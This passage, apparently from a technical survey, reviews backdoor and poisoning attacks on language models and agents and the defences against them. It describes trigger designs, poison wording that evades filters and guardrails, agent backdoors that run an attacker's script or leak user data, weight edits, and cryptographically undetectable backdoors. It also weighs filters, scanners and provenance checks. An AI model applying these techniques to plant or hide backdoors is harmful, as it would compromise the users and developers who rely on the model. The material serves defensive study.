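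Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on the same four data sets, adding an attack that rewrites the question in a biblical style. It found all the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of data set and attack, and no attack worked afterwards. The table compares GradSentry with GraCeFul on attacks that use rare words as triggers. The last column shows how much of an unpoisoned data set each filter keeps.

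| Data set | Recall, GraCeFul / GradSentry | F1 score, GraCeFul / GradSentry | Clean data kept, GraCeFul / GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5% / 100% | 93.9% / 71.5% | 52.5% / 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 95.7% / 99.9% |
| CoQA | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% | 77.6% / 99.9% |
| NQ | 99.4% / 100% | 99.7% / 97.6% | 91.7% / 99.4% |

GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters, so it discarded almost half of WebQA when none of it was poisoned. GradSentry does better on clean data, but its scores for clean and poisoned samples overlap on WebQA. Only about 56% of the samples it removed from the poisoned version were poisoned.

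GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the dataset from 1% to 90%. Clustering methods that keep the larger group fail once most of the data is poisoned, because the larger group is then the poisoned one. GradSentry is also fast, taking 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample.

According to Zhao and colleagues, poisoned samples score higher because they teach the model both the normal answer and the response to the trigger. Another possibility is that the score partly measures the length of the answer. Fine-tuning usually counts only the loss on the answer, in which case the sum for $G$ has one term for each answer token, and $G$ cannot have more non-zero singular values than the answer has tokens. The answer to a trivia question may have only two or three tokens, and the sentence about the link adds many more. A poisoned answer that only gave the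 wrong name might not stand out.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how GradSentry works. To make the gradient look normal, this attacker added harmless sentences to the question and kept at least half of the correct answer. GradSentry found all the poison, but the answers still ended with the same sentence about the link, so the test does not show whether length matters.

### Planting triggers in order to remove them

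*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes MB-Defense, a method that neutralises the attacker's trigger during training instead of filtering the data. It resembles PDB, the image defence that plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. The trainer plants four triggers, each in 1% of the training data. Each trigger is a rare pair of letters followed by a nonsense response. Kim and Lee expect the model to represent these triggers and the attacker's in a similar way, so unlearning the known triggers should also disable the unknown one.

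After training on the whole poisoned set, the trainer continues with 128 clean samples and copies of them that contain the planted triggers. The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

$x$ is an instruction and $y$ is its proper response. $x_d$ is the same instruction with a planted trigger, and $y_d$ is the nonsense response. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a response, and $\text{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term rewards the model for preferring the proper response even when the trigger is present. Kim and Lee set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.1.

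In one set of tests, four different triggers made Llama-2-7B respond rudely to between 84% and 96% of triggered instructions. MB-Defense reduced this to 0.9% or less. Training on the 128 clean samples without planting any triggers left three of the four attacks with success rates above 80%, so the planted triggers were essential to the defence. On a newer model, Qwen3-8B, the defence reduced the attack success rate to 0.5% or less, but the model followed only 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions properly, compared with 90% for a model trained without poison.

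The attacks poisoned 20% of the whole training set, while the defender's planted triggers made up only 4%. Kim and Lee's results therefore show that the method can work when the attacker has more samples than the defender. They do not show how well it works against the much smaller amounts of poison that an attacker could realistically add to a large corpus.

### A fixed count or a fixed share

Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents as models grow.

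Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also tried half and twice as much text for the two smallest sizes. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. They measured this using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict.

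One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to implant a backdoor, but 250 were enough for every size of model tested. The table shows the share of the training text that 250 documents made up, and how many documents of the same average length (1,680 tokens) would make up 0.1%.

| Model size | Training text | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
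| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

An attack that needs 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest if success depended on the poisoned share of the training data. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples required.

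If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, they make up a smaller share of a larger corpus and are harder to detect with filters that look for a group of unusual samples. The separation lemma for spectral signatures applies only if the squared distance between clean and poisoned samples is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$. If the documents in the largest model's corpus were about 1,680 tokens long, 250 poisoned documents would be roughly one in 620,000. With $\sigma^2=1$, the required distance would be about 1,900, compared with 24.5 when 1% of a class is poisoned. Such rare poison would have almost no influence on the direction of greatest variance.

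False alarms are less of a problem at this scale. A filter that wrongly removed 0.06% of the documents, GradSentry's rate on its two easiest clean data sets, would discard about 93,000 clean documents to find at most 250 poisoned ones, but more than 99.9% of the corpus would remain. Recall is the difficulty, because a filter would have to find 60% of 250 poisoned documents to reduce them to 100, the number that did not work. If the attacker published 10,000, it would have to find 99%.

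GradSentry may not be suitable for screening pretraining data, because Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning data. A developer would need an already trained model to calculate the gradients, and would have to run every document in the pretraining corpus through it. Souly and colleagues studied only simple backdoors, and found that continued training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

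### A backdoor that survives later training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The study also included the training that follows pretraining. Researchers from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, then trained them on clean data to work as agents that carry out tasks by entering commands on a computer.

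One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker could put on a web page for the agent to read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a company's computers. The table shows the results after all training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

| Model size | File path, success in any of 32 responses | Rare characters, success in any of 32 responses | File path, lowest possible average per response |
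|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% | 7.9% |

The 92.7% is not the chance that the agent runs the command when it meets the trigger once. Hu and colleagues generated 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the command. If each response has a probability $p$ of containing it, the chance of at least one success is

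$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

With a success rate of $p=7.9\%$ per response, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is already 92.7%. The average success rate for a single response could be much higher than 7.9%, because some prompts may trigger the backdoor nearly every time and others hardly ever, but it cannot be lower. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can reach many users, but the result is not comparable with attack success rates for image classifiers, which usually allow one attempt per image.

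The larger models were clearly more susceptible. All three were trained on the same corpus, so poisoning 0.1% of it exposed each model to the same amount of poison, about 100 million tokens in 500,000 short documents. The experiment shows that model size can affect susceptibility when the amount of poison stays the same. It can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters more, because the two always changed together.

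At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents totalling about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents totalling about 420,000 tokens, which was enough to make a model produce gibberish reliably. But in Hu and colleagues' test with the rare characters, the 4-billion-parameter agent gave the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. They trained only one model at this rate. The two studies differ in the trigger, the behaviour and the later training, so the count of 250 documents may not hold for every backdoor.

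The wording of the poison also mattered. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent responds to the trigger with the command. Others, such as technical notes and records of software changes, stated the rule in ordinary prose. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the imitated conversations worked on 3.2% of prompts and the prose on 92.7%. Prose is also harder to filter, because it has no fixed format and the file paths look normal. Nor would a capability test reveal the backdoor, since the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, as well as controlling the sources of the data. (A developer who downloads a pretrained model or recorded agent sessions may not be able to check those sources at all.)

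### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poison that a filter has missed, rather than dilute it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions.

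The model never answered in German after training on the poisoned lists alone. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 lists for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training does not explain the difference. Without clean data, even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers.

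In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with a request for numbers, so these lists alone don't establish which of the two goes with German. A small change to how the model handles number lists is enough to fit the data, and it has no visible effect on ordinary questions. The clean lists show that requests for numbers don't go with German, which leaves the name. Clean stop signs have a similar effect in an ordinary backdoor attack, since the classifier learns from them that the sticker is what matters.

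Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. If there are $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, the share of the hidden behaviour that appears in response to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, $L$ is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean samples of the same kind raises $L$ to 76%, while adding unrelated samples ($q=0$) leaves it at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions also prevented the backdoor. The formula does not explain why a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor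 from poisoned lists alone when there were at least 50,000 of them.

The effect also occurred in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7s. The classifier learned to respond to the patch on those digits, but labelled only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised that share to 60.5%. Here the poison was already harmful on its own, and the clean data made the trigger work on more kinds of digit.

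A developer who buys data from several suppliers might train a small model on each batch and test it for unwanted behaviour. The poisoned lists would pass this test and become dangerous only after the developer combined them with similar clean lists. Inspecting samples one at a time has a similar limit, because no single list of numbers shows that the model will learn to answer in German. GradSentry scores each sample independently of the rest of the training set, so the score cannot reflect an effect that depends on other samples. It might still detect the lists if their gradients were unusual for another reason, but neither team tested this.

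Testing the combined training set would be more informative, although the tester would still have to include the trigger in the questions. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing names, templates and other features that identify the source before combining data. In their German experiments, removing the names from all the samples prevented the backdoor every time. They have not tested this as a general defence, and a developer may not recognise the relevant feature. In their language experiments, they only fine-tuned two fairly small models, so it is not known whether clean data strengthens poison in the same way during pretraining.

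## Backdoors that arrive with the model or the code

The defences described so far assume that the poison is in the defender's own data and that the defender runs the training. Many developers instead start from a model that someone else trained, or hand the training to a contractor. In *BppAttack*, a 2022 paper on an attack against image classifiers, Zhenting Wang, Juan Zhai and Shiqing Ma object that training-time defences target poisoning "but ignore supply chain Trojan attacks". Their review covers activation clustering, spectral signatures, a defence by "Wang et al.", and the two studies of DP-SGD, one by Du and colleagues and the other by Hong and colleagues.

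A supply-chain Trojan is a backdoor that reaches the user inside a supplied model, training service or piece of code. The defence by "Wang et al." is an early version of NONE, which all three critics helped to develop, so they were not dismissing other people's work.

### Why the defences have nothing to find

Suppose a company downloads a traffic-sign classifier in which someone has already planted the sticker backdoor, then fine-tunes it on 10,000 of its own images, all clean and correctly labelled.

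1. The company screens its images. None of them is poisoned, so even a perfect filter removes nothing. Recall is undefined, because both the number of poisoned samples found and the number missed are zero. A filter that always removes a fixed share, such as spectral signatures, discards only clean images.
2. The company uses poison suppression. This changes how much its own images can alter the weights, but the poisoned images altered the weights earlier, on someone else's computer.
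3. The company fine-tunes the model. Starting from the attacker's weights $\theta^\dagger$, training minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\,y)$$

No image in this sum has a sticker, so a model that classifies stop signs with stickers as speed limits can have just as low a loss as one that doesn't. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't favour the model without the backdoor.

A single neuron shows how a backdoor can survive training on clean images. Suppose the neuron's output is $h=\max(0,\ w\cdot x+b)$, the next layer multiplies it by $a$, and $w\cdot x+b$ is positive only when the image contains a sticker. On every clean image, $h$ and the gradients of the loss with respect to $a$, $w$ and $b$ are all zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the neuron exactly as the attacker made it, however many clean images the company uses.

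In real networks, the neurons that respond to a trigger may also respond slightly to clean images, and changes elsewhere in the network can disturb them, so fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor. DP-SGD might make this less likely because its clipping limits how far clean images can move the model from the attacker's starting point, although its noise also moves every weight at random.

### Four routes

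Gu and colleagues were concerned in 2017 about outsourced training, where a customer sends data to a contractor and receives a finished model. The contractor can add poisoned samples, change the training procedure or edit the weights after training, and the customer cannot detect any of this by inspecting their own copy of the data. Wang, Zhai and Ma assume such an attacker, who fully controls the data, the training and the implementation.

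The user of a pretrained checkpoint (a saved set of weights) did not choose the supplier's training data or procedure. Several parties may also have handled the checkpoint, since public collections contain many modified copies of popular models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, so scanning the file for malicious code would not find it. This differs from ordinary malware in a model file, which runs when someone opens the file.

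Altered training code can plant a backdoor even when the user owns the data and runs the training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021) by tampering with the code that calculates the loss. The poisoned samples existed only briefly in memory, so the stored data set stayed clean. Attackers can also tamper with a defence that runs inside the same compromised software.

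*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) showed that a model's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect, can itself contain a path that responds to a trigger, whatever values the weights take. Such a backdoor may involve no poisoned samples at any stage.

### What the defences promised

The objection is correct, but a filter for poisoned data has not failed when it misses a backdoor that was never in the data, and most papers proposing these defences state this limit openly. Chen and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers who can manipulate the training process or the final model. *BppAttack* acknowledges that spectral signatures, as a training-time defence, does not match the attack's threat model. It also suggests that cleaning the data, or requiring a different training procedure, could stop attacks that rely on poisoned data alone.

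Yet some early papers could be read more broadly. In the abstract of the activation clustering paper, Chen and colleagues write that people who take a pretrained model from a catalogue may be unable to guarantee that their systems are safe. They add in the introduction that users often deploy models designed and trained by third parties. A reader could easily conclude that activation clustering protects those users.

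A training-time defence can help with a supplied model in one case, when an honest supplier unknowingly trained it on poisoned data and still has the data set. The user can then run the model on that data, record the activations and cluster them, without doing the first training run. But the user has to trust the supplier to hand over the complete set, because most of the defences cannot detect whether a dishonest supplier has left out the poisoned samples.

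### Combining clean data with an untrusted model

The boundary between poisoned data and a compromised model is less clear in practice, because much of the evidence for training-time defences comes from pretrained models. Razmi and colleagues' good results with DP-SGD and the 2026 certificates based on differential privacy both depend on a pretrained network. Neither result would apply to a backdoor already in that network.

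Filters can have the same weakness. GraCeFul and GradSentry, for example, calculate each sample's gradient with the supplied model, and the gradient depends on that model's prediction error. If the model already gives the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, this error is close to zero on the poisoned samples, and the gradient may no longer have the shape the filter is designed to detect. The published tests used ordinary public models such as Llama-2-7B, so they don't show how either filter would perform on a model that already has a backdoor.

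Some evidence comes from image classifiers. Wang, Zhai and Ma tried spectral signatures on 900 clean and 100 triggered CIFAR-10 images, although the method did not fit their threat model. It could not separate the two groups. The representations presumably came from the network the attacker had trained. In the test of NONE described earlier, the backdoor usually survived when the attacker controlled the first round of training. Both results suggest that a defender should take representations from a network the attacker has not touched, preferably one trained in-house.

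### Three points of attack on an AI agent

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compared attacks through data with attacks through a model. They fine-tuned language models to work as agents, using recorded sessions of another agent doing similar tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send confidential user information to the attacker's server. They tested the agents on τ-Bench, where an agent uses software tools to serve customers, and on WebArena, where it uses websites.

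In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recorded sessions. In the base-model attack, the attacker releases a backdoored model, which the developer fine-tunes on clean data. The paper introduces environment poisoning, in which the attacker controls a web page or tool that the recording agent, called the teacher, uses, and hides instructions there. If the teacher obeys them, its harmful action becomes part of the developer's training data, even though the attacker never had access to the data set.

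| Point of attack | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate, τ-Bench | Attack success rate, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | 100 on τ-Bench (2.5% of the clean data), 454 on WebArena (1%) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | None in the developer's data | over 90% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | 200 on τ-Bench (5% of the whole set), 1,242 on WebArena (2.3%) | 100% | 91.7% |

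The backdoored agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. On τ-Bench, direct poisoning never worked with 40 poisoned samples, but its success rate rose sharply from 1.0% with 80 samples to 97.1% with 100. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack worked on 47.0% of tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and on more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

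Only the base-model attack is a supply-chain Trojan in the sense used here. Boisvert and colleagues continued training the backdoored τ-Bench model on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean samples. On WebArena, the clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the poisoned samples left out. The agents got better at their tasks at first, but they kept the backdoor. The attacker had poisoned 50% of the original τ-Bench data and 25% of the WebArena data, which makes this a severe test of fine-tuning in one respect, and a weaker backdoor might fade sooner.

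Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, did not remove a backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues applied it to the τ-Bench agent trained on 5% poisoned data, using 200 clean tasks. After three epochs, the agent completed 45.3% of its ordinary tasks, up from 35.4%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks. Even if it had, an agent that leaked the data and then completed the task would have earned the full reward.

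Environment poisoning resembles prompt injection, in which hidden text tricks an agent while it is working. The same hidden text was the trigger in the final test, so the agent might have obeyed it even without poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues found that the injection alone worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the poisoned sessions raised these success rates to 100% and 91.7%.

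### How data screening did

In two of the three attacks, the developer's data contains poisoned samples that screening could in principle find. Boisvert and colleagues screened the data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. Each cell of the table gives the share of poisoned samples flagged, followed by the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Direct, τ-Bench | Direct, WebArena | Environment, τ-Bench | Environment, WebArena |
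|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0%, 0.9% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0%, 0.9% | 0%, 0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3%, 6.3% | 3.2%, 0.6% | 9.7%, 6.5% | 69.3%, 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0%, 0.2% | 1.0%, 0.8% | 0%, 0.4% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8%, 51.8% | 7.5%, 9.3% | 20.8%, 50.3% | 6.6%, 6.0% |

The guard models missed most of the poisoned data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged half of the clean τ-Bench sessions, because customers in them routinely give their addresses and card numbers. The only good result was AprielGuard's, on web sessions that contained the hidden instructions.

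Even there, about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack, because 225 samples produced some successes in the direct attack. But those successes may have been very few, and the smallest number of samples for which they report a high success rate on WebArena is 454. Their case is stronger on τ-Bench, where the guardrail that caught the most would still leave 158 of the 200 poisoned samples, and 100 were enough in the direct attack.

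These results are evidence against using guardrails as poison filters, but not against the filters in the earlier sections. Guardrails check for text that looks harmful, and a call to a logging tool usually looks harmless. GraCeFul and GradSentry, which don't check for harm, caught poisoned answers that all ended with the same link, so they might also catch sessions that all send data to one server. Boisvert and colleagues did not test any filter of this kind.

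### A backdoor without any poisoned data

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) planted a backdoor without using training data, by directly editing fewer than ten neurons of a finished language model. When the trigger appeared, the model issued a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. Zeng and colleagues point out that activation clustering and spectral signatures need access to training data, but this backdoor is only in the weights.

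On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built to work in a computer terminal, the backdoor worked in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and never in tests without the trigger. The figures for the larger Qwen3.6-27B were 51.0% and 83.7%, depending on how many examples the attacker used to fit the edit, although the paper describes it and another larger model as being as vulnerable as the 8B model. The edited Qwen model still scored close to the original on tests of mathematics and terminal work, so a buyer relying on such tests would not notice the backdoor.

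The attacker needs permission to change the weights, but does not have to be an outside supplier. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways to get that permission. So a company that collected and screened its own data and trained its own model could still deploy a backdoored one. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen the technique used in a real attack.

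Two days after publishing this work, Microsoft released *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a related security article on coding agents. It treats poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints together because either can lead an agent to run an attacker's code.

### Inspecting the finished model

A user who can't inspect how a model was trained can still check the model for backdoors. Microsoft says this is hard because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, extracts training data that the model has memorised, picks out recurring patterns, and uses them to reconstruct possible triggers. The scanner has to run the model but doesn't need to train it.

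AI News reported that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18. Backdoors that produce a fixed output are also easier to detect than those that insert a different security flaw into each program the model writes.

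Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for their own kind of edit. Without access to the original model, it flagged 91.4% of the edited test checkpoints and 9.7% of the clean ones. If ten checkpoints in a public collection of 10,000 had such an edit, the detector would flag about nine of them, but also about 969 clean checkpoints, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still help people choose which checkpoints to examine more closely.

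Comparing the model's weights with the originals should detect this edit much better, because fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, whereas the edit changes a few by a lot. In a Microsoft blog post that Pogorelec quotes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection requires this comparison and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The comparison doesn't help if the original already contained the backdoor. It may also miss a backdoor planted through ordinary fine-tuning, since that would change many weights too.

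Even a detector with access to both sets of weights can be impractical. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model, then flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of ordinary tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. They set its normal range using data somewhat different from the test tasks, as a real user might have to. For τ-Bench, most of that data came from a general collection of tool-use examples, and the detector flagged ordinary airline requests as abnormal.

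### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical inspection. They consider a customer who pays a dishonest supplier to train a classifier, and their two main results differ in what the customer can see.

In the first, the customer can only submit inputs and look at the answers. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\hat h$ the backdoored version. A tester $A$ tries to tell them apart and outputs 1 if it thinks the model is honest. For every efficient tester,

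$$\left|P[A^{h}=1]-P[A^{\hat h}=1]\right| \ \le\ \text{negl}(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the secret key and $\text{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. Anyone who has the key, however, can slightly change almost any input to alter the model's answer.

The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input by chance would have forged a signature. If a random guess succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, a tester making a billion guesses per second for a century would have a chance of about one in $10^{20}$ of succeeding.

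This result applies to any classifier whose inputs have enough room for a signature. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result does not cover a customer who can read the weights and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

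The second result does cover that customer, but only for particular kinds of model. The main kind uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only the weights that combine them. The supplier uses the customer's data unchanged and trains those weights honestly, but chooses the "random" waves to contain a hidden structure. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one whose waves are truly random, even given the training data and every weight. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. A similar result for a network with one hidden layer relies on a different assumption.

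This is the clearest objection to training-time defences, because the data is clean, the supplier follows the agreed training procedure, and the backdoor enters through the random numbers. A customer could prevent this by supplying those numbers, provided they could verify that the supplier used them.

If its cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem rules out an efficient scanner that works on every model. Scanners may still detect some backdoors, so the theorem is consistent with Microsoft's detection results. It also does not establish that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in the weights of a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to build networks whose backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning is not a general remedy either.

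### Provenance and signing

If inspection can't show whether a model is safe, a user can ask where it came from. A provenance record lists the original model, the data and software used, and every later modification. The supplier links this record to a particular file by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes, and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the file is the one the supplier signed.

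This would expose a Lazarus edit made after signing, whether by an intruder in a storage system or by someone who uploads an altered copy. It would not expose an edit that an employee with access to the weights made before signing. It also would not help with a model whose supplier unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, because the signature on that model is valid. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that signatures, hashes and records of origin improve transparency but do not establish that a model behaves safely.

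Provenance is most useful when combined with other checks. Users can compare a modified checkpoint with a signed original. A record of the training data could let someone screen that data with the methods in the earlier sections, if the supplier releases it. Zeng and colleagues recommend that model collections display a model's origin and audit status before download. They also advise users to limit an agent's permissions, log what it does and require approval before it runs important commands. These last measures don't depend on finding the backdoor, so they still help when every check on the model has missed it.

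### Retraining from scratch

A user who does not trust a supplied model can discard its weights and train a new model from random starting values. This removes any backdoor that exists only in the old weights, including one that no test could detect, but not necessarily backdoors that came by other routes.

| Where the backdoor is | What the user has to replace besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Only in the weights | Nothing |
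| In the supplier's training data | The poisoned samples |
| In the training code | The code, including any compromised libraries |
| In the architecture | The part of the design that responds to the trigger |
| In the choice of random numbers | The source of those numbers |

Retraining a small image classifier may take only minutes, but retraining a language model is usually infeasible. Souly and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, which takes about 26,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens. Few users have that much computing power, and avoiding the expense is the main reason to download a pretrained model.

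A developer who can afford to train a model from scratch also needs a new corpus, most of which will come from the public web. Attackers can publish poisoned documents there, so the developer again has to look for a few hundred of them among many millions.
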